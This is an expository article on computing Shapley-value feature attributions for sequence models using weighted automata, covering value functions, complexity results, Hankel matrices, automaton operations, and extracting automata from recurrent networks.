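# Explaining sequence models with weighted automata: how feature attribution becomes tractable

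## Crediting each symbol of an input sequence

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained model by assigning each part of the input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to that output. One of the most widely used versions uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Nobody can compute this formula exactly for most neural networks on inputs of realistic size. Exact computation is feasible for a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that gives every string a number by multiplying matrices. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proved a first version of this result, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended it to further variants of the score.

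Researchers have proposed weighted automata as readable stand-ins for neural networks. This assumes that automata are more transparent than networks, but Marzouk and de la Higuera found no formal argument for that assumption in the literature. If explanations that are intractable for a network can be computed efficiently for an automaton, that is at least the start of such an argument.

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A sequence model is a function f from strings to real numbers. It might give the probability that a film review is favourable, or count how often some fragment occurs. For an input string w with n symbols, attribution measures how much each symbol contributed to f(w).

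Changing one symbol at a time and observing the output fails when symbols have overlapping effects. If a review contains two negative words and either would be enough to make the model classify it as negative, replacing one of them changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shapley's method instead averages a symbol's effect over every possible context.

### The Shapley formula

A coalition is the set of positions whose symbols stay as they are in the input. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S, namely the model's output when only the symbols in S are known. What "output" could mean for a half-known string is a real difficulty, but the formula takes v as given. The score of position i is

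φ(i) = Σ over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of positions in S. The second bracket is the change in output when the symbol at i joins the symbols already known. The first is a probability. Shuffle all n positions at random, and it is the chance that exactly the positions in S come before i: there are |S|! orders for the positions before i and (n − |S| − 1)! for those after it, out of n! in total. So the score is the average change that a symbol makes on being revealed, when the symbols of the string come to light one at a time in random order. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, define it in this second way.

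What follows relies mainly on two properties of the formula. The first, efficiency, is that the scores of all positions add up to v(all positions) − v(no positions). In any single order of revelation, the changes telescope from the empty coalition to the full one, and averaging over orders preserves the total. When v(no positions) is the model's average output, the scores therefore sum to the difference between the output on w and that average. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, give the example of a sentiment classifier with an average output of 0.5 and an output of 0.29 on "Sorry! I wish that went better", so the scores of the words sum to −0.21.

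The other property is linearity in the model. If v is linear in f, and f is a weighted sum of simpler models, then each position's score under f is the same weighted sum of its scores under the simpler models. An algorithm can therefore split a model into simpler ones and explain each separately.

Shapley scores also give zero to a position that never changes v, and equal scores to two positions that are interchangeable in v. No other rule for dividing the total has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and based their case for these scores on a uniqueness theorem of this kind. The theorem takes v as given and doesn't specify how to get it from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, surveyed the ways people had done this, found that they give very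 different scores, and concluded that the uniqueness result had become meaningless.

### Filling in the missing symbols

Sequence models take complete strings, so something has to go into the positions outside the coalition. There are three standard choices.

The baseline value function uses one fixed reference string r of the same length as w. To compute v(S), it takes the symbols at the positions in S from w and all others from r, then applies f to the resulting string. Efficiency then means that the attributions sum to f(w) − f(r), which involves no average.

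For the interventional value function, the fillers come from a string z drawn from a background distribution over strings. The symbols of z are copied into the positions outside S, and f is averaged over all such draws. The draw does not depend on the kept symbols, but the fillers all come from the same z, so they retain any dependence on one another. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the interventional score equals the average of baseline scores when r follows the background distribution.

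The conditional value function also averages over the background, but only over strings that agree with w on the kept positions: v(S) = E[ f(z) | z agrees with w on S ]. This is undefined if the background never produces the kept symbols together, so Marzouk and de la Higuera require every probability in their background model to be positive. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with this value function, then approximated it by treating the features as independent, which in practice produces interventional scores.

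When the background draws every position independently, the interventional and conditional value functions are identical. Otherwise they can differ even for very simple models. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-variable example that also applies to strings. Let f be 1 if the first symbol is "a" and 0 otherwise, and let the background produce aa or bb with probability 1/2 each. The input is aa. Under conditional filling, fixing the second symbol also fixes the first, so v(2) = 1 and each position scores 1/4, even though the second symbol has no effect on f. Under interventional filling, v(2) stays at 1/2, so the first position scores 1/2 and the second scores 0.

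Janzing and colleagues consider this a decisive objection to conditional scores. In their view, attribution concerns a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand does not change the others. Sundararajan and Najmi add that an auditor checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from these scores that it depends on a forbidden feature. They also found the effect in real data. A linear model they fitted to records of 442 diabetes patients used three of the ten available features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well.

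There is something to say on the other side. Interventional filling puts together strings that may never occur. In the two-symbol example it evaluates f on ab, and a model trained only on aa and bb could do anything there. Conditional filling stays with strings that the background can produce, at the cost, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note, of having to estimate conditional expectations. It also splits credit between correlated features, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) demonstrates on linear models. Whether that is a defect depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the function f does with its input should prefer interventional scores, and the causal argument seems right for that purpose. Someone who wants to know what a symbol reveals about the likely output, given how strings arise, has a use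 for conditional ones. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that studies should state which ones they made. (Whether Shapley scores can mislead even with the value function settled is a separate objection.)

With a fixed set of positions, all three value functions are linear in the model, which matters a lot later. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional scores can fail to be linear. Their example adds f₁ = y², a function of y alone, to f₂ = x, a function of x alone. At x = 5, y = 5, the score of y is 22.5 under f₁ and 0 under f₂, but 13.25 under the sum. These scores don't add up because f₁ is treated as a game with one player and the sum as a game with two. If f₁, f₂ and their sum are all treated as functions of both x and y, then y scores 11.25 under f₁, 2 under f₂ and 13.25 under the sum, as linearity requires.

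### The string aab

In a small example, the alphabet is {a, b}, f counts the occurrences of "ab" in a string, and the input is aab, so f(aab) = 1. The background is uniform over the eight strings of length three, so positions are independent and the interventional and conditional scores are equal. Each value below is the unweighted average of f over the strings that match the kept symbols.

| Kept positions | Strings in the average | v |
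|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 1/2 |
| 1 | aaa, aab, aba, abb | 3/4 |
| 2 | aaa, aab, baa, bab | 1/2 |
| 3 | aab, abb, bab, bbb | 3/4 |
| 1, 2 | aaa, aab | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | aab, abb | 1 |
| 2, 3 | aab, bab | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | aab | 1 |

With n = 3, the weight in the Shapley formula is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a coalition of one position and 1/3 for a coalition of two. For the final "b" the formula gives

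φ(3) = 1/3 × (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8.

The same calculation gives φ(1) = 1/8 and φ(2) = 0. The three scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the output (1) and the average output (1/2), as efficiency requires.

The zero is surprising because the middle "a" and the final "b" form the only "ab" in the string. It follows from linearity. The function f is the sum of two simpler functions, one that detects "ab" at positions 1 and 2 and another that detects it at positions 2 and 3, so the middle symbol's score for f is the sum of its scores for the two detectors. The first detector requires a "b" in the middle position, so the "a" there scores −3/8. The second requires an "a" there, so the same symbol scores +3/8. The two scores cancel, which means that a score of zero does not show that a symbol is irrelevant. Mosca and colleagues make the related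 point that a word's contribution to a text depends so heavily on its neighbours that scores for single words can oversimplify.

An input's baseline scores depend heavily on the reference string. With aaa as the reference, only the final symbol differs from the input, so the scores are 0, 0 and 1. With bbb as the reference, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The final "b" gets no credit because the reference already has a "b" there. Averaging the baseline scores over all eight possible references gives 1/8, 0 and 3/8 again.

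### The price of an exact score

The table has eight rows because a string of three symbols has 2³ coalitions. A string of n symbols has 2ⁿ, and each coalition's value is an average over every way of filling the gaps. When the coalition is small, there are exponentially many ways to fill them. Over an alphabet of k symbols, the full table involves (k + 1)ⁿ terms. That is 27 for aab, about 3.5 billion for 20 symbols over {a, b}, and about 4 × 10²⁸ for 20 letters of the English alphabet.

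The number of terms alone does not prove the problem hard, since an algorithm might avoid writing them all out. In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It is #P-hard if such an algorithm could be used to count the solutions of any of those problems in polynomial time, which most researchers believe is harder still. Marzouk and colleagues call a kind of score tractable if some algorithm computes it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the model, the size of the background distribution and the length of the string. In their theorem for automata, the time may also depend polynomially on the size of the alphabet.

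Computing exact scores is intractable for neural networks in general. Earlier exact methods for networks enumerate all the coalitions, according to *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method sorts coalitions into groups, computes guaranteed bounds on the change in output within each group, and splits groups until the bounds are tight enough. It handles far larger problems than enumeration does, but its running time can still be exponential in the worst case. Most practitioners instead estimate the scores by sampling.

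When positions are independent, the main obstacle to computing the scores is computing the model's average output, not the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ. By efficiency, the scores for an input w sum to f(w) minus the average output, so the average can be recovered from f(w) and the scores. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as computing the average. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved the converse for independent backgrounds by showing that an algorithm for average outputs can be used to compute the scores with only polynomial extra work.

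Their proof uses a neat trick. Choose a number z > 0 and rewrite the input at random, keeping each symbol independently with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise drawing a replacement from the background. Multiply the expected output by (1 + z)ⁿ. The result equals

V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + Vₙzⁿ

where Vₖ is the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of k positions. The random rewriting is itself an independent background, so each choice of z costs one average output, and n + 1 choices determine all the coefficients. For aab the sums are 1/2, 2, 5/2 and 1. At z = 1 they total 6. To check this directly, note that each position then holds the input's symbol with probability 3/4, so the expected number of "ab" is 3/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 3/4, and 8 × 3/4 = 6. Since the Shapley weights depend only on the size of the coalition, it is enough to run the procedure on the other positions twice, once with position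 i held at its own symbol and once with position i always drawn from the background. The two sets of sums give the score of i.

So for independent backgrounds, whether a model's scores are easy to compute depends on whether its average output is. The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing it, and therefore the scores, is #P-hard for logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid activations. Dependence between positions can make the scores even harder to compute. They also proved that conditional scores become intractable even for trivial classifiers when the background is a naive Bayes model, in which a single hidden variable links all the features. Exact attribution for sequences therefore needs a class of models whose outputs are easy to average over exponentially many strings, preferably without assuming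 that the symbols are independent.

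## Weighted automata and the operations that combine them

Averages over exponentially many strings are cheap for a weighted automaton because its output is a product with one factor per symbol. An automaton with s states consists of a start vector α (a row of s numbers), an end vector β (a column of s numbers) and an s × s matrix A(σ) for each symbol σ of the alphabet. Its value on the string w = w₁w₂…wₙ is

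f(w) = α A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(wₙ) β

We compute the value of a string w by starting with the row α, multiplying by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and multiplying the final row by β. The size of the automaton is its number of states, s. The row always has s entries, so a string of n symbols takes about ns² multiplications. We can also draw the automaton as a graph, in which the entry in row i and column j of A(σ) is the weight of an arrow labelled σ from state i to state j. The value of w is then a sum over all paths labelled w, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

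The function from the aab example, which counts the occurrences of "ab", needs three states. The start vector is (1, 0, 0), the end vector is (0, 0, 1), and the matrices are these:

| | A(a) | A(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

On aab the row goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) after the first "a", stays at (1, 1, 0) after the second, and becomes (1, 0, 1) after the "b". Multiplying by the end vector picks out the third entry, so f(aab) = 1. The first entry of the row is always 1. The second is 1 exactly when the last symbol was an "a", and the third is the number of times "ab" has occurred so far. Reading a "b" adds the second entry to the third and clears the second. On abab the row ends at (1, 0, 2).

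### Familiar machines as special cases

A deterministic finite automaton is in one state at a time, moves to at most one next state on each symbol, and accepts a string if it ends in one of its designated accepting states. It can be written as a weighted automaton with a single 1 in the start vector, at most one 1 in each row of each matrix, and a 1 in the end vector for every accepting state. Accepted strings then have value 1 and all others have value 0. For example, if rows 1 and 2 of the counter's A(a) are both changed to (0, 1, 0), a string has value 1 if it contains "ab" and 0 otherwise, so abab has value 1 instead of 2.

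Hidden Markov models (HMMs) fit the same form. An HMM produces a string from a Markov chain that the observer doesn't see. At each step, the chain is in some state i, emits the symbol σ with some probability, and then moves to state j with some probability. Let the entry of A(σ) in row i and column j be the product of these two probabilities, let α be the distribution of the first state, and fill β with ones. The value of w is then the probability that the HMM's output begins with w. Marzouk and colleagues represent all their HMM backgrounds this way and prove that HMMs include backgrounds with independent positions, Markov chains and the empirical distribution of any finite dataset. The uniform background of the aab example needs only one state. Both of its matrices are the number 1/2, so each string of length n has value 1/2ⁿ.

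An automaton's weights don't have to be probabilities and can be negative. So HMMs are strictly less expressive than weighted automata that compute probability distributions over strings, as *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) points out.

### Which functions automata compute

A function from strings to numbers is a rational series if some weighted automaton computes it. The name comes from an algebraic definition, which starts from functions that are non-zero on only finitely many strings and combines them by addition, concatenation and repetition. Schützenberger proved in 1961 that the two definitions give the same functions, a result that *Rational Transductors* (2026) calls fundamental to the theory.

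There is also a test that makes no mention of machines. Arrange the values of f in an infinite table with a row for every string u and a column for every string v, and enter f(uv), the value of u followed by v. This is the Hankel matrix of f. For the function that counts "ab", part of it looks like this, with ε for the empty string:

| | ε | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
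| ab | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The three rows above form such a set, so the rank of the whole matrix is at least 3. The number of times "ab" occurs in uv is the number in u, plus the number in v, plus one if u ends in "a" and v begins with "b". Every row is therefore a weighted sum of three fixed rows: one that is 1 everywhere, one that gives the number of times "ab" occurs in v, and one that is 1 where v begins with "b" and 0 elsewhere. This means the rank is also at most 3, so it is exactly 3.

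Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974 proved that a function is a rational series exactly when its Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that this rank is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to compute the function. For example, no automaton with two states can count "ab". *Hankel Matrices for Weighted Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2015) credits Cobham with showing that the functions of rank 1 are exactly the multiplicative ones, such as the probability of a string whose symbols are drawn independently from one distribution.

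This short proof follows Kiefer (2020), *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*. Suppose an automaton with s states computes f. Then f(uv) is the row vector the automaton has computed after reading u, multiplied by the column vector A(v)β. The Hankel matrix is therefore a product of two matrices, the first with s columns, so its rank is at most s.

Conversely, if the Hankel matrix of f has rank r, we can choose r endings whose columns are linearly independent and build an automaton from them. After the automaton reads u, its row vector lists f(uc) for each chosen ending c. After it reads the next symbol σ, the entries become f(uσc). Each of these values is the entry for u in the column for σc, which is a fixed weighted sum of the chosen columns. The coefficients of these sums form the matrix for σ.

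With the endings ε, b and ab, this construction gives another automaton that counts "ab". Its start vector is (0, 0, 1), its end vector is (1, 0, 0), and its matrices are these:

| | Matrix for a | Matrix for b |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

On aab the row becomes (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and finally (1, 1, 2). The three final entries are the counts for aab, aabb and aabab. (Ayache and colleagues extract automata from trained networks by applying a version of this construction to values they get by querying the network.)

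Two automata with the same number of states can compute the same function with different matrices. Kiefer proves that any two smallest automata for a function differ only by a change of basis, meaning that an invertible matrix turns the rows of one into the rows of the other. This limits how readable automata are, because the function determines how many states are necessary but not what each state stands for. In the first counter the states have obvious meanings, and in the second they are predictions about three possible continuations. An arbitrary change of basis would give states with no simple description.

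Weighted automata allow exact answers to questions about the functions they compute. Kiefer tests whether two automata with s and t states agree on every string by building an automaton for the difference of their values. The procedure collects the row vectors this automaton can reach, keeping a new one only if it isn't a weighted sum of those already kept, so it keeps at most s + t. If each of these gives zero when multiplied by the end vector, the two automata agree everywhere. If not, the procedure finds a string of fewer than s + t symbols on which they differ. The number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of s + t. A similar procedure, applied once forwards from the start vector and once backwards from the end vector, reduces any automaton to the smallest one that computes the same function.

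### Automata as linear recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a row of numbers, its hidden units. In a second-order network, each new hidden unit is a weighted sum of products of one input coordinate and one old hidden unit. Most such networks then apply a non-linear function to this sum. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, considered second-order networks without the non-linear function.

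If each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the symbol's own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the input only selects one matrix, and the update multiplies the hidden units by it. A weighted automaton performs the same update. Rabusseau and colleagues proved that every weighted automaton with s states corresponds to a linear second-order network with s hidden units, and vice versa.

The equivalence doesn't extend to the recurrent networks that people usually train, because these apply a non-linear function at every step. Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing interventional attribution scores is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, even when positions in the background distribution are independent.

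The output of the linear networks, unlike that of non-linear ones, is linear in each input vector separately, and Rabusseau and colleagues use this property for learning. If the input at a position is (1/2, 1/2) instead of a one-hot vector, the output is the average of the outputs for "a" and "b" at that position. With (1/2, 1/2) at every position, a single run gives the average output over all strings of that length.

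### Summing over all strings of a given length

The same calculation without the halves gives the total weight, which is the sum of the automaton's values over all strings of length n:

Σ f(w) = α (sum of A(σ) over all symbols σ)ⁿ β

Multiplying out the power on the right produces one term for every string, since each term comes from choosing a symbol at each position. For the counter, A(a) + A(b) has rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Starting from (1, 0, 0), three multiplications give (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 4). The total is 4, and dividing by the eight strings gives 1/2, the average output in the first row of the table for aab. For strings of 20 symbols, twenty multiplications give a total of 4,980,736 over 1,048,576 strings, or 4.75 occurrences of "ab" per string.

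With k symbols in the alphabet, adding the matrices takes about ks² operations and the n multiplications take about ns². The saving comes from the distributive law. Because each string's value is a product with one factor per position, the sum over symbols can move inside the product and run at each position separately. An arbitrary function on strings has no such factors, and summing it means visiting every string. (The calculation also works with different matrices at different positions, which makes the chain of matrices a tensor train.)

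### Adding and multiplying automata

Adding the values of two automata with s and t states gives an automaton with s + t states. Its start vector puts the two start vectors side by side, and its end vector stacks the two end vectors. Each of its matrices has the corresponding pair of matrices along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the two automata from interacting. Multiplying a start vector by a constant multiplies every value by that constant, so differences and weighted sums also need only s + t states.

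Multiplying values takes the Kronecker product of matrices. For matrices M and N, the Kronecker product M ⊗ N replaces each entry m of M by the block mN. If M is s × s and N is t × t, the result is st × st. The useful fact about it is the mixed-product identity:

(MN) ⊗ (PQ) = (M ⊗ P)(N ⊗ Q)

Let one automaton compute f with α, A(σ) and β, and let the other compute g with α′, B(σ) and β′. The Kronecker product of two numbers is their ordinary product, so f(w)g(w) is the Kronecker product of two chains of matrices. Applying the identity at each link turns it into one chain:

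f(w) g(w) = (α ⊗ α′) (A(w₁) ⊗ B(w₁)) … (A(wₙ) ⊗ B(wₙ)) (β ⊗ β′)

The result is also a weighted automaton. Each of its states pairs one state from each machine, so it has st states. Kiefer estimates that building it takes about ks²t² operations.

The product lets us average f without assuming that the symbols are independent. Suppose g(w) is the probability of a string w under an HMM with t states. The average of f under that HMM is the sum of f(w)g(w) over all strings of length n, which is the total weight the product automaton gives those strings. For the "ab" counter, the product's matrices have 3t rows, however strongly the symbols depend on each other under the HMM.

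Taking the product of automata multiplies their numbers of states, so ten automata with three states each have a product with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Minimizing the product sometimes helps. For example, the product of the "ab" counter with itself, which computes the square of the count, has nine states, but its Hankel matrix has rank five, so five states are enough.

But there is no general remedy for this growth in size. Suppose a logical formula consists of clauses that must all hold, and each assignment of true or false to its n variables is written as a string of n symbols. A deterministic automaton with at most 2(n + 1) states can check one clause, since its states only need to record the position and whether the clause already holds. The product of the automata for all clauses has value 1 on the assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the rest, so computing its total weight means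 counting the satisfying assignments, a standard #P-hard problem. An algorithm built from products therefore runs in polynomial time only if the automata stay small enough, and the simplest way to ensure this is to fix the number of products. The formula that Marzouk and colleagues give for interventional scores uses four projections, each of which multiplies sizes as a product does, and one subtraction, whatever the length of the input.

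### Several tapes, and summing one of them out

A multi-tape automaton reads several strings of equal length in parallel, one symbol from each at a time. It has a matrix for each combination of symbols that can appear at one position, and otherwise works like a single-tape weighted automaton. A two-tape automaton is a weighted transducer, and its value T(w, u) measures some relation between the strings w and u. Even a one-state transducer can compute the probability that random errors turn u into w, if the errors at different positions are independent.

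Projection combines an automaton f with a transducer T. It weights the first tape by f and sums that tape out, which leaves a function of the second tape alone:

h(u) = Σ f(w) T(w, u), over all strings w of the same length as u

The result is also a weighted automaton, whose matrix for a symbol τ is the sum of A(σ) ⊗ T(σ, τ) over all symbols σ of the first tape. This holds because the mixed-product identity merges the two chains of matrices into one, and the distributive law moves the sum over strings inside the product, as it did for the total weight. Projection removes one tape and leaves any others, so if T has only one tape, the result is a number. This number is the total weight of one automaton when the other assigns 1 to every string.

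For example, let each symbol of u survive with probability 3/4 and turn into the other symbol with probability 1/4. The transducer has one state, with T(a, a) = T(b, b) = 3/4 and T(a, b) = T(b, a) = 1/4. Projecting the "ab" counter through it gives an automaton for the expected number of "ab" after the errors. Its start and end vectors are those of the counter, and its matrices are weighted averages of A(a) and A(b):

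| | Matrix for a | Matrix for b |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 3/4, 0 | 1, 1/4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 0, 0, 3/4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

On aab the row becomes (1, 3/4, 0), then (1, 3/4, 3/16), then (1, 1/4, 3/4), so the expected count is 3/4. The random rewriting that Van den Broeck and colleagues use in their proof gives the same number at z = 1, because it is the same process when the background is uniform over two symbols. Other values of z change only the probabilities in the transducer. Holding one position at its own symbol, or always drawing it from the background, means using a different matrix at that position. Each of their n + 1 average outputs can therefore be computed with a short chain of matrix multiplications, so exact Shapley scores for weighted automata are tractable whenever the background draws positions independently.

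The four operations take the following amounts of computation, up to constant factors, when the matrices have no pattern of zeros that would reduce it. Here s and t are the sizes of the two automata, k is the size of the alphabet, and k′ is the size of the alphabet on the tape that remains after projection.

| Operation | Result | States | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | f(w) + g(w) | s + t | k(s + t)² |
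| Product | f(w) g(w) | st | ks²t² |
| Total weight | sum of f over strings of length n | none: a number | (k + n)s² |
| Projection of a transducer | sum of f(w) T(w, u) over w | st | kk′s²t² |

Each additional tape multiplies the number of matrices by the size of its alphabet, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of tapes. Marzouk and colleagues prove that product and projection take polynomial time when the number of tapes is fixed, and their constructions use at most four tapes.

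### Thresholds and division

Many models classify by comparing a score with a threshold, which weighted automata can't do in general. For example, a weighted automaton with two states can compute the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s in a string. Let f be 1 when this difference is at least zero and 0 when it is negative. In the Hankel matrix of f, the entry in the row for i copies of "a" and the column for j copies of "b" is 1 exactly when i ≥ j. These entries form an infinite triangle of ones, so the matrix has infinite rank and no weighted automaton computes f.

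This limitation matters less for attribution, which only concerns strings of one length at a time. Any function on strings of a single length has an automaton that computes it, and in the example above, a counter with a number of states proportional to the length is enough. In other cases, the automaton can be exponentially large. Marzouk and colleagues show that a weighted sum of decision trees converts into a weighted automaton in polynomial time, but that computing baseline scores is NP-hard once the sum is thresholded. A polynomial-time thresholding operation on automata, even for a single length, would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. It is much safer to attribute a classifier's score than the label it derives from that score.

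Division can also produce a function that no finite weighted automaton computes. A two-state automaton computes the function that maps each string to its length plus one. In the Hankel matrix of the reciprocal, the entry in the row for a string of length i and the column for a string of length j is 1/(i + j + 1). Taking one string of each length gives the Hilbert matrix, whose finite square corners are all invertible, so the rank is again infinite. This is a particular problem for conditional scores, because a conditional expectation divides by the probability of the symbols in the coalition. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe it as the major difficulty in their construction, and they avoid it for Markov chains by building an automaton for the reciprocal directly.

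## Extracting a weighted automaton from a trained network

A trained network has no transition matrices, and usually no weighted automaton computes exactly the same function. The goal of extraction is therefore an automaton of manageable size whose values are close to the network's outputs. The measures of closeness that researchers have used can give very different results for the same automaton.

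### Filling a block of the Hankel matrix

Spectral extraction, the method of Ayache and colleagues, builds an automaton from a finite block of the Hankel matrix. It fills this block by querying the network, so it needs only the network's outputs and no training data or access to hidden units.

The algorithm first samples strings and collects all their beginnings and endings. It runs the network on each beginning u followed by each ending v, which gives a block H of the Hankel matrix. It also runs the network on every uσv, which gives one more block H(σ) for each symbol σ. A singular value decomposition then writes H as a sum of matrices of rank 1 in order of decreasing size, and these sizes are the singular values. Keeping the r largest terms gives an approximation H ≈ PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. The automaton has r states and these vectors and matrices:

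α = h S⁺,  A(σ) = P⁺ H(σ) S⁺,  β = P⁺ h′

Here h is the row of H for the empty beginning, h′ is the column for the empty ending, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which, unlike the inverse, exists for every matrix. If H has the same rank as the full Hankel matrix and r equals that rank, the automaton reproduces the function exactly.

The function that counts "ab" shows what happens when r is too small. With the beginnings ε, a and ab and the endings ε, b and ab, the singular values are about 2.88, 0.65 and 0.53. Keeping all three gives an exact counter. Dropping the smallest leaves a two-state automaton that gives aab the value 0.64 instead of 1 and the empty string 0.38 instead of 0. On ten repetitions of "ab" it returns about 193 instead of 10, because each further "ab" multiplies the value by roughly 1.9 instead of adding 1. This is a harsh case because none of the three singular values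 is small, but it shows that an automaton with tolerable errors on short strings can still be useless on long ones.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata. The machines behind these problems have 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. For each problem, they trained a network with two recurrent layers to predict the next symbol, then extracted automata with up to 100 states from blocks of up to 1,400 by 1,400 strings.

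The first measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the strings that the true source tends to produce. The ratio of the network's perplexity to the automaton's is 1 when the automaton does equally well. The best ratio on the competition's test strings was above 0.93 for every listed problem except two, where it was 0.37 and 0.75. The second measure, NDCG₅, compares the automaton's ranking of the five most likely next symbols with the network's, and equals 1 when the rankings match. The automata score lower on this measure. Of the 47 problems in the table of best results, 28 have an NDCG₅ above 0.9, but 12 are below 0.8. On problem 34, the perplexity ratio is 0.999 but the NDCG₅ is only 0.57.

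One reason for the disagreement is that this version of perplexity weights each string by its probability, so mistakes on rare strings hardly count. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because for each problem they come from the number of states and block size that did best on the evaluation strings.

The algebra does not guarantee that the automaton's values are positive, even when the automaton approximates a probability distribution. For problem 34, the automaton with the best perplexity gave negative values to 41% of the test strings, and Ayache and colleagues replaced those values with 10⁻³⁰ before taking logarithms. Such an automaton can still be used as the model to explain, but not as a background distribution.

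They also tested two real datasets. On sensor readings of fuel consumption in trucks, with 18 symbols, the automata reached a perplexity of about 1.35, where the best possible value was 1.25. On English verbs spelled out in 33 characters, doubling the number of beginnings and endings from 400 to 800 clearly improved the predictions, which suggests that the smaller blocks had missed useful information. On the problems they examined more closely, automata with only 25 states seemed almost optimal to them.

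The size of the alphabet limits the method because every symbol needs its own block. With 800 beginnings and 800 endings, an alphabet of 23 symbols means filling about 15 million cells, and a vocabulary of 32,000 words means filling about 20 billion. The method can also miss long-range dependence. If a symbol only matters 50 positions later and the sampled strings are shorter than that, its effect never appears in the block.

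### Learning from counterexamples

Query learning compares the automaton with the network on new strings and uses any disagreements to improve it, whereas spectral extraction never checks the finished automaton this way. The approach goes back to L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a deterministic finite automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query returns the value of one string. An equivalence query tests whether the current guess agrees with the target on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

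L* keeps a table of values with a row for each of several beginnings and a column for each of several endings. The table is again a piece of the Hankel matrix. Adding any symbol to any of these beginnings should give a row that matches one already in the table. If it always does, the distinct rows become the states of the next guess. If not, the algorithm enlarges the table. In Borja Balle and Mehryar Mohri's 2015 weighted version, the new row only has to equal a weighted sum of rows already in the table.

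Running the network once answers a membership query, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about a network exactly. Kiefer's test doesn't apply because it needs two automata. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) replaces the equivalence query with a search for counterexamples that uses the network's hidden units. The paper extends an approach that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used in 2018 to extract deterministic automata.

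The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, initially containing only the empty string. It takes the most promising string h and runs both models on it. If the outputs differ by at least a tolerance e (0.05 in the experiments), h is a counterexample and the automaton is trained further. Otherwise, longer strings that begin with h are worth trying only if h puts the network into a condition that the search hasn't already covered.

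To judge this, Okudono and colleagues fit a function p that takes the network's hidden state after a string and predicts the automaton's row vector after the same string. They fit p by Gaussian process regression on the strings visited so far, and refit it when it is inconsistent with them. If p places h near more than M earlier strings, the search drops h. Otherwise, it extends h by each symbol of the alphabet and queues the resulting strings, with higher priority the further p places h from all the strings visited before.

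Two row vectors x and y count as near each other when

Σ βᵢ² (xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/s

where β is the automaton's end vector and s its number of states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their values then differ by less than e. The search has no guarantee of ending, so Okudono and colleagues also accept the automaton as equivalent once the most promising candidate is longer than any string the network could have seen in training.

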